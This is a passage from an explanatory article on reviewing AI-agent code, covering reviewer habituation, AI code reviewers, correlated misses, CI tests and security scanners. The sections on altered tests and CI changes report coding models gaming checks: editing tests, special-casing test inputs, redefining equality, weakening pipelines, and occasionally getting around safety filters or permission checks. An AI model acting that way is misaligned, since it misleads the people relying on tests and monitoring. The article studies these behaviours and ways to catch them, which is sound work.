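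Participants looked at labelled code for longer, and the difference grew with the code's complexity. They spent about 5 seconds more on a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and 15 seconds more on a 25-line passage, an increase of 60%. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equal thoroughness, since people reading closely make shorter jumps. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure who found them. The extra time may still have been useful, because in an earlier eye-tracking study they cite, people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults.

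*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese et al., 2026) tested whether people's choice of a security fix depends on who they think wrote it. It analysed answers from 79 master's students and 14 professionals, who chose between two LLM-written fixes for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one fix and an LLM the other, and let them change their minds. Participants abandoned their choice 17% of the time when told an LLM had written it, and 6% of the time when told a human had. The difference came from the students, while the professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label. With only 14 professionals, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias among them.

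All the fixes worked, so the experiment does not show whether suspicion helps people reject bad code. The results do hint that professionals trusted the tests too much. Participants knew that every fix had passed its tests, and professionals mentioned security in only 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took correctness for granted because of the tests and judged the fixes on other qualities.

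Hour-long experiments can't show how a reviewer behaves after seeing a hundred acceptable changes from the same agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent pull requests in public GitHub projects, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the rest only left comments. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79.

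In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agent pull requests and 37.8% of human ones in the same projects. By June, the approval rate for human pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about ten percentage points higher, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that repeated good experiences led people to inspect less. They argue that if reviewers had merely learned that agents deserve more trust, they would have approved more changes but inspected each one as closely as before.

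That argument is weak, because the number of comments mostly reflects how many problems reviewers find, and better code has fewer. Reviews that end in approval also tend to need fewer comments, which helps explain why the people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and all the main agents improved during 2025. They argue that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, but experience grows over time, so the two are hard to separate. People may also learn to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks. Median review time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this is measured from when the pull request was opened, so the increase probably reflects a longer queue.

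The study shows that people approve more agent code and write less about it as they gain experience, but it does not show whether they miss more faults. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often experienced reviewers and newcomers miss faults, either by planting faults in agents' pull requests or by tracing later failures to individual approvals. Approval also started low, so some of the rise may be a justified correction of the suspicion found in the experiments.

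### Losing the cues

As the first section described, reviewers can no longer use the name on a pull request to decide how closely to read if an agent may have written the code. Visible effort is no longer much of a guide either. A game developer told Khojah and colleagues that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason, because "they went through the effort of writing this", while the same complexity from an AI just seems odd.

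Polish has also become a poor guide to whether code is correct. In the experiment by Iannone and colleagues, 86% of participants said readability influenced their choice between fixes, and 82% said comments did. These used to be reasonable signs of a careful author, but an agent can produce tidy, well-commented code whether or not the logic is right. An interviewee told Newman and colleagues about one such case, in which an AI-written change fixed the reported problem but would have broken the way people nearly always view their mail. The team realised this only after merging it.

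Without reliable cues, reviewers fall back on their own assumptions about AI. In the eye-tracking study, 12 of the 32 participants said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more looked for poor style and inconsistency, because they expected the logic to be sound, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. The same pull request can therefore get a different review depending on who reviews it. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

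The experiments test this mechanism only indirectly. Khojah and colleagues added an AI label but did not remove information about a known colleague. A more direct test would show reviewers the same faulty change attributed to a trusted engineer, a beginner or an agent, and compare how often they find the fault.

Teams can give reviewers new cues. The labels in the eye-tracking study included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of the code's purpose. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% had given reviewers more context about the author's intent or seen colleagues do so, and respondents rated this among the most helpful changes to the review process. One engineering manager asks the team to submit a written plan with each change, explaining the design and the reasons for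 it. A reviewer can then compare the code with a decision that somebody made, but if the agent also writes the plan, the reviewer still can't tell whether anyone has thought about the change.

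## AI systems as code reviewers

Many teams now have a language model read each pull request before a person does, or instead of one. Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. A model does not get tired towards the end of a long queue, but whether it can make up for tired human reviewers depends on how many faults it finds that the other checks would miss.

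### From pull request to comment

Copilot's reviewer works in much the same loop as a coding agent but with different instructions. When the login change arrives, the harness gives the model the changed lines. A team can add an instruction file with priorities for the review, such as test coverage or readability (GitHub, 2025). The changed lines alone may not show whether a change is safe, so the model can also look elsewhere in the repository, such as at other code that uses the count of wrong passwords. Since September 2026, the reviewer has had more command-line tools for checking the code, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). In November, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced an adaptive setting that gives routine changes only a quick pass.

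The model then lists possible faults, and a second pass filters the list to remove false alarms. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two ways of doing this. In Lite, the cheapest of Copilot's three tiers, four AI reviewers read the change separately, and Copilot posts a comment only if enough of them flag the same issue. In the Balanced and Max tiers, another AI reviewer checks the findings and can open files outside the change. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but a separate file showed that the app already handled this, so Copilot had reason to drop the warning.

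Voting reduces false alarms, but it also discards faults that only one reviewer notices. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a certain fault and a 10% chance of raising a certain false alarm, all independently. If one report is enough, Copilot comments on the fault 76% of the time and raises the false alarm 34% of the time. If at least two reviewers must agree, the figures drop to 35% and 5%.

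The findings that remain appear as comments on the pull request, often with a fix that the author can apply in a couple of clicks. Comments alone do not stop a merge. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found no pull request in its data that an AI reviewer had approved or formally rejected without human involvement. A team can, however, add a branch rule that blocks merging until every comment is resolved. Copilot now resolves its own comments when a new version of the code addresses them, so under such a rule the model also judges whether the author has fixed the problems it reported.

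### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure a reviewer's accuracy. Precision is the share of its comments that point to real problems, and recall is the share of the real problems that it comments on. Suppose a batch of pull requests contains 10 problems and an AI reviewer posts 8 comments. Six of the comments each identify a different problem, and the other two are false alarms. The reviewer's precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%.

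A reviewer can raise its recall by commenting on anything suspicious, but this lowers its precision. Recall matters more for a safeguard because any missed fault may reach users. However, low precision can also let faults through if developers see so many false alarms that they stop reading the comments.

GitHub's own results, as Pogorelec reports them, are close to this example:

| Copilot tier | AI reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
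|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4, with voting | 57% | about 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3, plus a checker | 61% | about 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | 8, plus a checker | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Balanced had the highest precision, at 75%. The experiments with Lite and Balanced covered 1.4 million pull requests, while GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, so some of the difference may come from the code reviewed rather than the tier. At these prices, a team with 300 pull requests a month would pay about $57 a month to review each one once with Lite, or $2,370 with Max.

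Precision is fairly easy to measure, because people can check each comment. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the faults, which nobody has for real code. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), GitHub's benchmark of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, compiles its list of faults from several sources. A reviewer isn't penalized for missing a fault that every source also missed, so true recall is probably lower than the reported figures.

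### Tests with known faults

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report a much lower estimate in *CR-Bench-v2*. They traced bugs reported in public projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then gave AI review agents each pull request along with the rest of the repository. The full set has 584 cases. Even the strongest agents found only about a third of the known defects, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

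This result is better than it looks, because every fault in the set had already got past whatever checks the project used at the time and into its shared code. People and tests tend to miss such faults, so catching a third of them would be a real addition to the existing safeguards. However, the projects are public, and some models' training data may include the later fixes. The comparison also does not show how many false alarms a team would have to read for each extra fault caught.

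AI reviewers also have trouble following long discussions. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models and review tools on pull requests that went through several rounds of comments and corrections. The two review tools had consistently low recall and struggled with faults whose evidence changed from one round to the next. This matters for agent-written code, which tends to need more rounds.

Companies that sell AI review publish higher numbers, but these depend heavily on who runs the test. Greptile's tool caught 82% of the faults in the company's own benchmark, which had only 50 data points. When its competitor Augment Code ran an evaluation on the same five repositories, Greptile scored 45%. DeepSource, also a vendor, reports both figures in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*. GitHub's figures of 57 to 67% are also a vendor's estimates of its own product, though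 they rest on far more data.

### What developers do with the comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025, the same conversations in which AI-generated code took extra rounds of review. Among suggestions that included replacement code, developers adopted 56.5% of those from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents.

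But the agents made 88,011 suggestions and people only 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. They also had to read or skip some 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt.

An unadopted suggestion can still draw attention to a real fault. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that developers or other reviewers had replied to. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In another 24.0%, however, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, and in 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it but the researchers could find no matching change in the record. The adoption rate therefore understates how often the agents were right about the problem. These figures don't cover suggestions that nobody answered, which are the majority: about 85% of the conversations that an agent started ended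 with its first comment.

Agents' suggestions also made code slightly longer and more complex, while human suggestions made it slightly simpler. These small differences could add up over thousands of changes, and more complex code is harder for the next reviewer to read.

### Faster decisions without better reviews

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group, examines whether AI reviewers change the review process as a whole. It covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026, and divides each project's history into three periods: before AI review, with simple LLM reviewers, and from the first review by an AI agent onward.

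Reviews became faster in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and in projects that made little use of early LLM reviewers but then adopted agents quickly. For every thousand changed lines, the time from opening a pull request to a decision fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 in the first group and from 10.4 to 5.9 in the second. Review times did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on early LLM reviewers.

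Dividing review time by the size of the change may exaggerate the gain. A 100-line change that takes one day counts as ten days per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change that takes two days counts as only two. In the projects that became faster, agents were more often involved in large changes, so reviews involving agents would look efficient even if each one took longer. Part of the gain is probably still real, because in those projects, reviews that an agent started, or that several agents took part in, were 16 to 48% less likely than human-only reviews to take more than two days, after adjusting for other factors.

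Agents seem to save time mainly by doing the first inspection. In 75 to 95% of the reviews that agents started or carried out in groups, an agent summarised the change and a person then replied with a single short comment. One reply read "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. This could be a sensible division of work or automation bias, and the conversation record looks the same either way.

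The study found no improvement in review quality, which it measured by "review smells" rather than the number of faults caught. Review smells are warning signs in the process, such as a change of more than 500 lines, an empty description, or one reviewer who handles at least half of an author's pull requests. In the two later periods, 69 to 76% of human-only reviews had at least one smell, compared with 73 to 94% of reviews that involved bots or AI. Most of the increase came from reliance on the same reviewer, which affected 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those with agents.

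That increase is nearly automatic, since a tool that reads every pull request will review at least half of each author's work. It is little evidence of whether the reviews were careless, but it does show that many projects now have a single model review most of their code, so that model's blind spots affect everything they merge.

Chowdhury and Ferdous found that projects merged 45.2% of the 281 agent-written pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. They attribute the lower rate to irrelevant comments, because in 60% of the abandoned pull requests that only bots had reviewed, fewer than a third of the comments contained words associated with serious problems. But they did not count such words in the pull requests that projects merged, so those may have had just as many irrelevant comments. The gap is at least as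 likely to exist because people comment on the changes they want and leave the rest to the bots.

### When two checks miss the same faults

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Let q be the share of faults that each of two checks misses, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses. A ρ of 0 means that a miss by one check says nothing about the other, and a ρ of 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is

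q² + ρq(1 − q).

The first term is the share that both would miss if they were independent. The second is the extra share they miss because their errors coincide. If each check misses 30% of faults, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both checks miss | Faults that the second check adds, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 30% | 0 |

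If the misses of two checks have a correlation of 0.5, the second check catches half as many of the defects the first one missed as an equally accurate, independent check would. A team therefore can't tell from an AI reviewer's accuracy alone how much protection it adds.

GitHub's benchmark allows a rough estimate of the error correlation ρ for two current models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With a budget of $3 per review, the best setup with one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and the two models together caught 66.2%. If each model alone missed 38.7% and their errors were independent, the pair would have caught 85%. Catching only 66.2% implies that ρ is about 0.8.

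The true correlation may well be lower. The two models shared the $3, so each probably did less work than the single model and would have caught fewer bugs alone. If each caught only 55%, the implied correlation is about 0.55. The filter may also have removed some correct findings. Even so, two models from competing companies seem to miss many of the same bugs.

This overlap does not have to mean that the models think alike. Some faults are simply hard to see from the code, and any reviewer, including a person, will tend to miss them. Other shared errors have more specific causes, and the remedy depends on the cause:

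| Cause of the shared error | Example in the login change | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The author's session | The agent wrongly concluded early on that another file resets the counter | A reviewer with a fresh context |
| The model | The model tends to overlook errors when two logins arrive at once | A different model |
| The request | Nobody asked what happens if a stranger enters the wrong passwords | A person who knows the customers |

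A reviewer with a fresh context starts without the conversation in which the author agent wrote the code. It still reads the author's description and comments, and a confident but false claim in them could mislead it too. Pogorelec reports that separate runs of one model can find different bugs and that models from different companies can find bugs their rivals miss, so a fresh context and a second company's model can both help. The gain from the second company's model was 4.9 percentage points at the same cost, but the benchmark was small enough that a few bugs could change the result.

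A model that reviews its own code might also show self-preference, a tendency to judge its own output more favourably than equally good work by others. Unlike with a shared blind spot, the model could recognise the same fault in someone else's code. Such self-review is common. In the study of review conversations, the same agent wrote and reviewed the code in 94% of the 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code. Since August 2026, Copilot has been able to review pull requests from GitHub's own coding agent automatically, as GitHub (2026) announced.

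When agents commented on agent-written code, 30.9% of the conversations led to a related change, compared with 24.5% when they commented on human-written code. This is somewhat reassuring, because agents can evidently find things to correct in their own work. But self-preference would mainly lead agents to leave out comments, and we can't see missing comments in the data. A direct test would be to give a model the same faulty code with and without signs that the model wrote it, and count the faults it reports in each case.

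### Adding a reviewer or replacing one

Supporters of AI review argue that it catches routine faults within minutes and leaves people free to think about design. This division of labour fits what each kind of reviewer tends to write. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, more than 95% of agents' comments were about defects or improvements to the code. People also asked what a change was for, and these questions made up 31% of their comments on human-written code. Some of their comments explained how the project works, and developers adopted 75.8% of suggestions that passed on such knowledge, the highest rate for any kind of suggestion.

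Some evidence suggests that people do not use the freed time this way. On agent-written code, only 17% of human comments were questions about purpose or design. As described earlier, Newman and colleagues found that using AI in review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research by Duma and colleagues in which people who took part in reviews of AI-generated pull requests often steered the agent instead of examining the code independently.

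Many reviews of agent-written code have no visible human participant. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found visible human participation in 15.9%. Of the pull requests with a recorded review, only agents reviewed 58.8%. Some maintainers presumably read the code without commenting, so these figures overstate how much of it no person read.

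The earlier example shows what is at stake. With 300 pull requests a month, 30 of them faulty, an attentive person caught 60% of the faulty ones and an overloaded person caught 40%. Suppose an AI reviewer also catches 60%, and the correlation between its misses and the person's is 0.5. For two checks with different miss rates q₁ and q₂, the share that both miss is

q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)),

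which gives these results:

| Reviewers | Faulty pull requests missed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Overloaded person | 18 |
| Attentive person | 12 |
| AI reviewer | 12 |
| Overloaded person and AI reviewer | 11 |
| Attentive person and AI reviewer | 8 |

For a team with overloaded reviewers, AI review reduces missed faults by about seven a month, a large benefit for a few hundred dollars. But the team missed only four a month before agents tripled its volume, and none of the combinations in the table brings the number back down to that level. A manager might also remove the human reviewer, because once the AI reviewer is in place, an overloaded human catches only about one more faulty pull request a month, while an attentive one catches between three and four.

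Critics of replacing human reviewers with AI argue that it also removes the accountability between colleagues and the shared knowledge of the code that human review provides. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* also lists mentoring junior developers as an aim of review. Better models will catch a larger share of defects, but if one agent writes the login change and another reviews it, the team may have nobody who knows how the lockout works when customers call.

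## Tests and build checks as a gate

CI applies the same automated checks to the three-hundredth pull request of the month as to the first. Rerunning them costs little compared with a reviewer's time, so a team short of reviewers will rely on them more. The protection they give depends on the quality of the tests and on how the code came to pass them.

### What a passing check proves

A passing check shows that one version of the code built and passed the existing tests, but it is little evidence about cases those tests don't cover. Suppose the login project has one test that a correct password still works after four wrong ones, and another that the account locks after five. A change that never resets the count of wrong passwords after a successful login would pass both tests, but it would lock customers out at their fifth typing mistake, even if the mistakes were months apart.

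Teams could tolerate such gaps when people wrote the code. A programmer trying to build a sensible lockout would probably think of resetting the count even if no test required it, so code that passed a few cases probably handled similar ones too.

A coding agent also starts from a request, but it receives every test failure as feedback and often keeps working until the failures stop. If it fits the code to the tests instead of the request's purpose, the tests are no longer a fair sample of how the code behaves, and passing them is weak evidence that the code works. People also tinker with code until it passes, but an agent can make far more attempts in an hour.

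Passing a test suite is also weak evidence of security unless the suite includes security tests. Compagna (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks, passed the functional tests 59.8% of the time and the security tests only 19.0% of the time.

### Repeated attempts

Let f be the chance that a wrong patch passes the tests. If an agent submits n wrong patches and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

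1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 5%, the chance is 23% after five attempts, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty.

An agent normally stops at the first patch that passes, which may be a correct one. The team therefore also needs to know how many of the passing patches are wrong. If each attempt has a chance c of being correct, and correct patches always pass, that share is

(1 − c)f / (c + (1 − c)f),

as long as the agent keeps trying until something passes. With f still at 5%, the results are:

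| Chance that one attempt is correct | Share of passing patches that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 2% | 71% |

Passing the same tests is much weaker evidence that a patch is correct on a hard task than on an easy one. A person who kept failing would probably give up or ask a colleague, but an agent with no limit on attempts may eventually find a wrong patch that passes.

Real attempts are not independent, so the 64% could be too high or too low. A model tends to repeat its mistakes. If all twenty patches contained the same error, the chance of at least one passing would stay at 5%. But each failure message reveals more about what the tests check, so later patches are more likely to pass, whether or not the code is right.

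*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the effect of letting models submit several times and see which tests had failed. The average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on ordinary tasks and from 33% to 38% on tasks that only a rule-breaking solution could pass.

### Special-casing and altered tests

The researchers created those impossible tasks by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the instructions implied 2. They told models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant the model had broken the rules.

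GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks from real software projects with one altered value, but only 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the exact test input and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

These rates come from tasks with no legitimate solution, so they greatly overstate how often models behave this way in ordinary work. But real projects do contain outdated and mistaken tests, and a task that is merely too hard can look much like an impossible one to an agent.

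Newer models do this less, though still often. *Reward Hacking*, notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives results for another set of impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 passed by using a trick 45.0% of the time, or 37.5% when told not to use one. The figures for the newer Claude Mythos Preview were 37.5% and 20.0%.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. In the company's own use, monitoring caught the model getting around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which could still mean up to 100 cases per million. That figure isn't specific to tests, and it excludes anything the monitoring missed.

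### Patches that pass but are not ready to merge

An agent can pass every test without cheating and still produce a patch that a project would not accept. Four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for real bug reports. Nearly all of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and they did not know which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

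Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the original problem. The comparison was harsh on the agents because, unlike human authors, they had no chance to respond to comments, but it was lenient because the maintainers ignored missing tests.

Current models probably do better. FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, grades patches on hidden tests and code quality. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 46.3% on the benchmark's main set in June 2026, compared with 34.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 25.5% for GPT-5.5. Because the score combines tests and quality, it does not show how many of the patches that passed the tests were poorly written.

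Some problems appear only when someone next changes the code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed agents through sequences of three tasks on the same code. When agents built on earlier agents' changes, at most 24% of sequences stayed fully resolved through all three tasks. The agents could not see the tests from earlier tasks, so they could not tell when they had broken something that used to work.

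This result partly supports relying on CI, which would normally run those earlier tests. As long as those tests still passed, agent-written code was as good a starting point for the next task as the developers' own code. None of the measured structural features predicted later problems.

### The tests that agents write

CI can protect new behaviour only if somebody adds tests for it. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that, in public GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, the share of agents' pull requests that added or changed tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from Codex, which first appeared in the data in May and accounted for most of the pull requests by July. The share for Devin, another agent, stayed at about a third.

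Tests included with a code change do not necessarily exercise the new code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran projects' test suites with and without the agents' tests to measure coverage, meaning which of the changed lines were executed. Among merged pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests increased coverage in 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

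In many of the Java cases without a coverage gain, existing tests already covered every changed line. In the rest, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. Some deletions were presumably legitimate because the feature being tested had been removed. In Python, three quarters of the pull requests without a gain added tests, but those tests did not run the changed lines. That share is surprisingly high, and some tests may not have worked in the researchers' environment.

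Error-handling code had the least coverage. Tests missed 86.0% of the added lines in Java's error-handling blocks and 81.0% in Python's. In the login change, such lines might decide whether people can log in when the database that stores the count is unavailable.

A test can also run code without checking the result. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) looked for assertions, the statements that compare what the code did with what it should have done. It found only weak assertions or none in 80.2% of agents' changes to test files. This figure overstates the problem for two reasons. The study counted only added lines, so a changed file could already contain good assertions. It also classed simple true-or-false checks as weak, although a lockout test, for example, should check whether the account is locked. Among newly created test files, which have no earlier assertions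 to miss, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

Unlike these three studies, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people. It covered 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects and compared changes of similar size within the same project. In a typical project, 55.0% of pull requests with agent involvement changed tests, compared with 45.8% of human ones. Tests covered about half of the new lines in both groups, with no significant difference. Of the tests added with agents' help, 6.4% had no assertion of their own, compared with 10.6% of the tests people added, although people more often put their checks in separate helper functions.

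Agents' tests seem about as good as developers' tests, at least for Java, but that is not enough to offset a higher volume of changes.

Agents differ more clearly from people in how they maintain existing tests. In the same study, they added tests more often than people did but modified and deleted them less often. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In its experiment, seven combinations of agent and model had to find and update the tests affected by 314 past code changes. The agents mostly ran the tests and fixed the failures. They did worst on stale tests, which still pass but don't properly check the new behaviour.

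Suppose the team lowers the lockout limit from five wrong passwords to three. A test that enters six wrong passwords still passes, but it would also pass if the limit had stayed at five. An agent that responds only to failures has no reason to open that test.

There is little evidence that agents deliberately weaken tests in real projects. Milanese and colleagues found that 0.79% of the existing tests modified in pull requests with agent involvement lost all their assertions, compared with 0.49% in human ones. A few projects accounted for most of these cases, and some may have been harmless reorganisation. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 performance fixes in which agents changed tests, and only three removed any tests. In one project, however, Codex regenerated many stored files of expected output. This is routine after an intended change, but it also makes the tests accept whatever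 the new code produces.

### Changes to the checks themselves

The instructions for CI usually sit in the same repository as the code, so an agent may be able to edit the checks its change has to pass, for example by skipping a failing test or letting a job continue after an error. Ghaleb (2026) found in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* that CI/CD configuration files made up only about 1% of the files agents changed. Builds succeeded 75.59% of the time when a pull request changed these files and 74.87% when it did not. Ghaleb concludes that these changes are as reliable as ordinary code, but build success is not enough to show this, because removing a check also makes a build more likely to succeed.

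Projects merged 67.77% of the agent pull requests that touched CI files and 71.80% of the others, which suggests they were at most slightly more cautious about CI changes. *What 220,000 Pull Requests Reveal About Where Coding Agents Actually Excel* cites a study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues in which Python projects merged more than 90% of agents' CI and build changes. The rates may differ because the Python study sorted pull requests by their main task rather than by whether they touched CI files.

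Reviewers take longer over changes that mix application code with CI or infrastructure files. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that agent pull requests of this kind took 3.24 times as long to merge. None of these studies counted how often an agent weakened a check. To find out, researchers would need to compare what each pipeline enforced before and after the change.

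### Stronger tests and what they cost

A team can start by making existing tests read-only for the agent or requiring their owner to approve any edit. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, read-only tests worked well against models that cheated mainly by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but did not stop models from writing code that recognised the test inputs. Requiring approval also takes reviewers' time, because many legitimate changes involve updating tests. For example, if the lockout limit drops from five to three, someone has to update the test that checks for five.

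Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, prevent the agent from fitting its code to them. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests eliminated almost all passes obtained by breaking the rules, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. OpenAI warns that tests written for one particular change may unfairly reject other correct solutions. An agent that can resubmit many times and see each result also gradually learns what the hidden tests contain.

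Clearer instructions take less effort. On the short problems with contradictory tests, the rate at which GPT-5 passed by breaking the rules fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain flawed tests. On the tasks from real projects, the same kind of prompt helped much less, but an option to hand the task to a person lowered the rate from 54% to 9%. That option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and it requires someone to be available to take over.

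Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small deliberate errors in the code, such as changing "five" to "six", and runs the tests on each broken version. If the tests still pass, they would probably miss a real error of that kind. *SWE Atlas* (2026) used this method to grade tests written by agents. In one task, it replaced a whole mail-handling function with a line that returns zero. GPT-5.4 had tested the function only on messages the program had already processed, for which zero was the right answer, so its test passed on the broken version.

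The main drawback of mutation testing is computing time. If a test suite takes ten minutes, running it on 200 deliberately broken versions of the code takes 33 hours of machine time, although a team can reduce this by breaking only changed lines and running only the tests that reach them. Some of the deliberate errors also don't change the program's behaviour, and people waste time trying to catch them.

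Property-based testing replaces a few chosen examples with a general rule and many random inputs. For the login change, the rule might be that an account locks only after five wrong passwords since the last successful login. A tool tries thousands of sequences of right and wrong passwords, and would soon find the fault in which the count never resets. If a fault affects a share s of the generated inputs, the probability that n random inputs reveal it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. A fault that affects 1% of inputs has a 63% chance of appearing within 100 tries and a 99% chance within 500. A fault that affects one input in a million would probably not appear in either run. Fitting code to thousands of changing inputs is also much harder than fitting it to five fixed ones. However, somebody has to state the right rule for the tool to check.

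Formal proof doesn't rely on examples. A proof checker verifies that the code meets a precise specification for every possible input, so repeated attempts can't produce a lucky pass unless the checker has a fault. Writing such proofs used to take too much work for most software, but the amount of work is probably falling fast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. A proof can't make up for a flawed specification, though. One could prove that an account always locks for ten minutes after five wrong passwords, and a stranger could still use that rule to lock customers out.

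All these methods test one change at a time, but agents' changes can also conflict with each other. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) point out in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* that agents may submit pull requests to the same repository at the same time. Tripling the number of open changes from ten to thirty increases the number of pairs that could conflict from 45 to 435.

A merge queue reduces this risk, but the second test run uses computing time and can delay merging. With a 20-minute test suite, a queue that handles one change at a time can merge at most 72 a day. Busy teams can test changes in batches, but when a batch fails they must find which change caused it. The queue catches only conflicts that a test covers. If one agent switches from counting wrong passwords per account to counting them per device, while another adds a warning that relies on the per-account count, both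 changes can pass the queue unless a test checks the warning.

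## Security flaws in agent-written code and the scanners that look for them

Because ordinary tests seldom check what an attacker could make a program do, many teams add static analysis, secret scanning and dependency checks to CI. These scans take few resources to run on every change, and a team can require a change to pass each one before merging it. All three mainly look for known patterns, so their value depends on how many flaws in agent-written code match those patterns.

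### What the scanners read

Static analysis examines source code without running it. The simplest tools search for risky text, such as a call to a function that executes whatever it receives. Better ones trace data through the program, for example from the username box on a login page to a database query. The tool reports a flaw if nothing along the way makes the username safe, because an attacker could then type database commands into the box and have them run.

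Simple patterns also raise false alarms. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, built a scanner for eight classes of weakness to compare pull requests. An early version of one pattern, meant to find file paths that an attacker could manipulate, also matched harmless import statements and inflated the count for that class about 150-fold.

Secret scanning searches the changed lines, and often the project's whole history, for passwords, keys and access tokens. It recognises many tokens by a prefix or length that the provider always uses, and others because they look random, so it can easily spot a cloud provider's key but may miss a database password such as "winter2026". It also can't always tell a working credential from a dummy value in a test.

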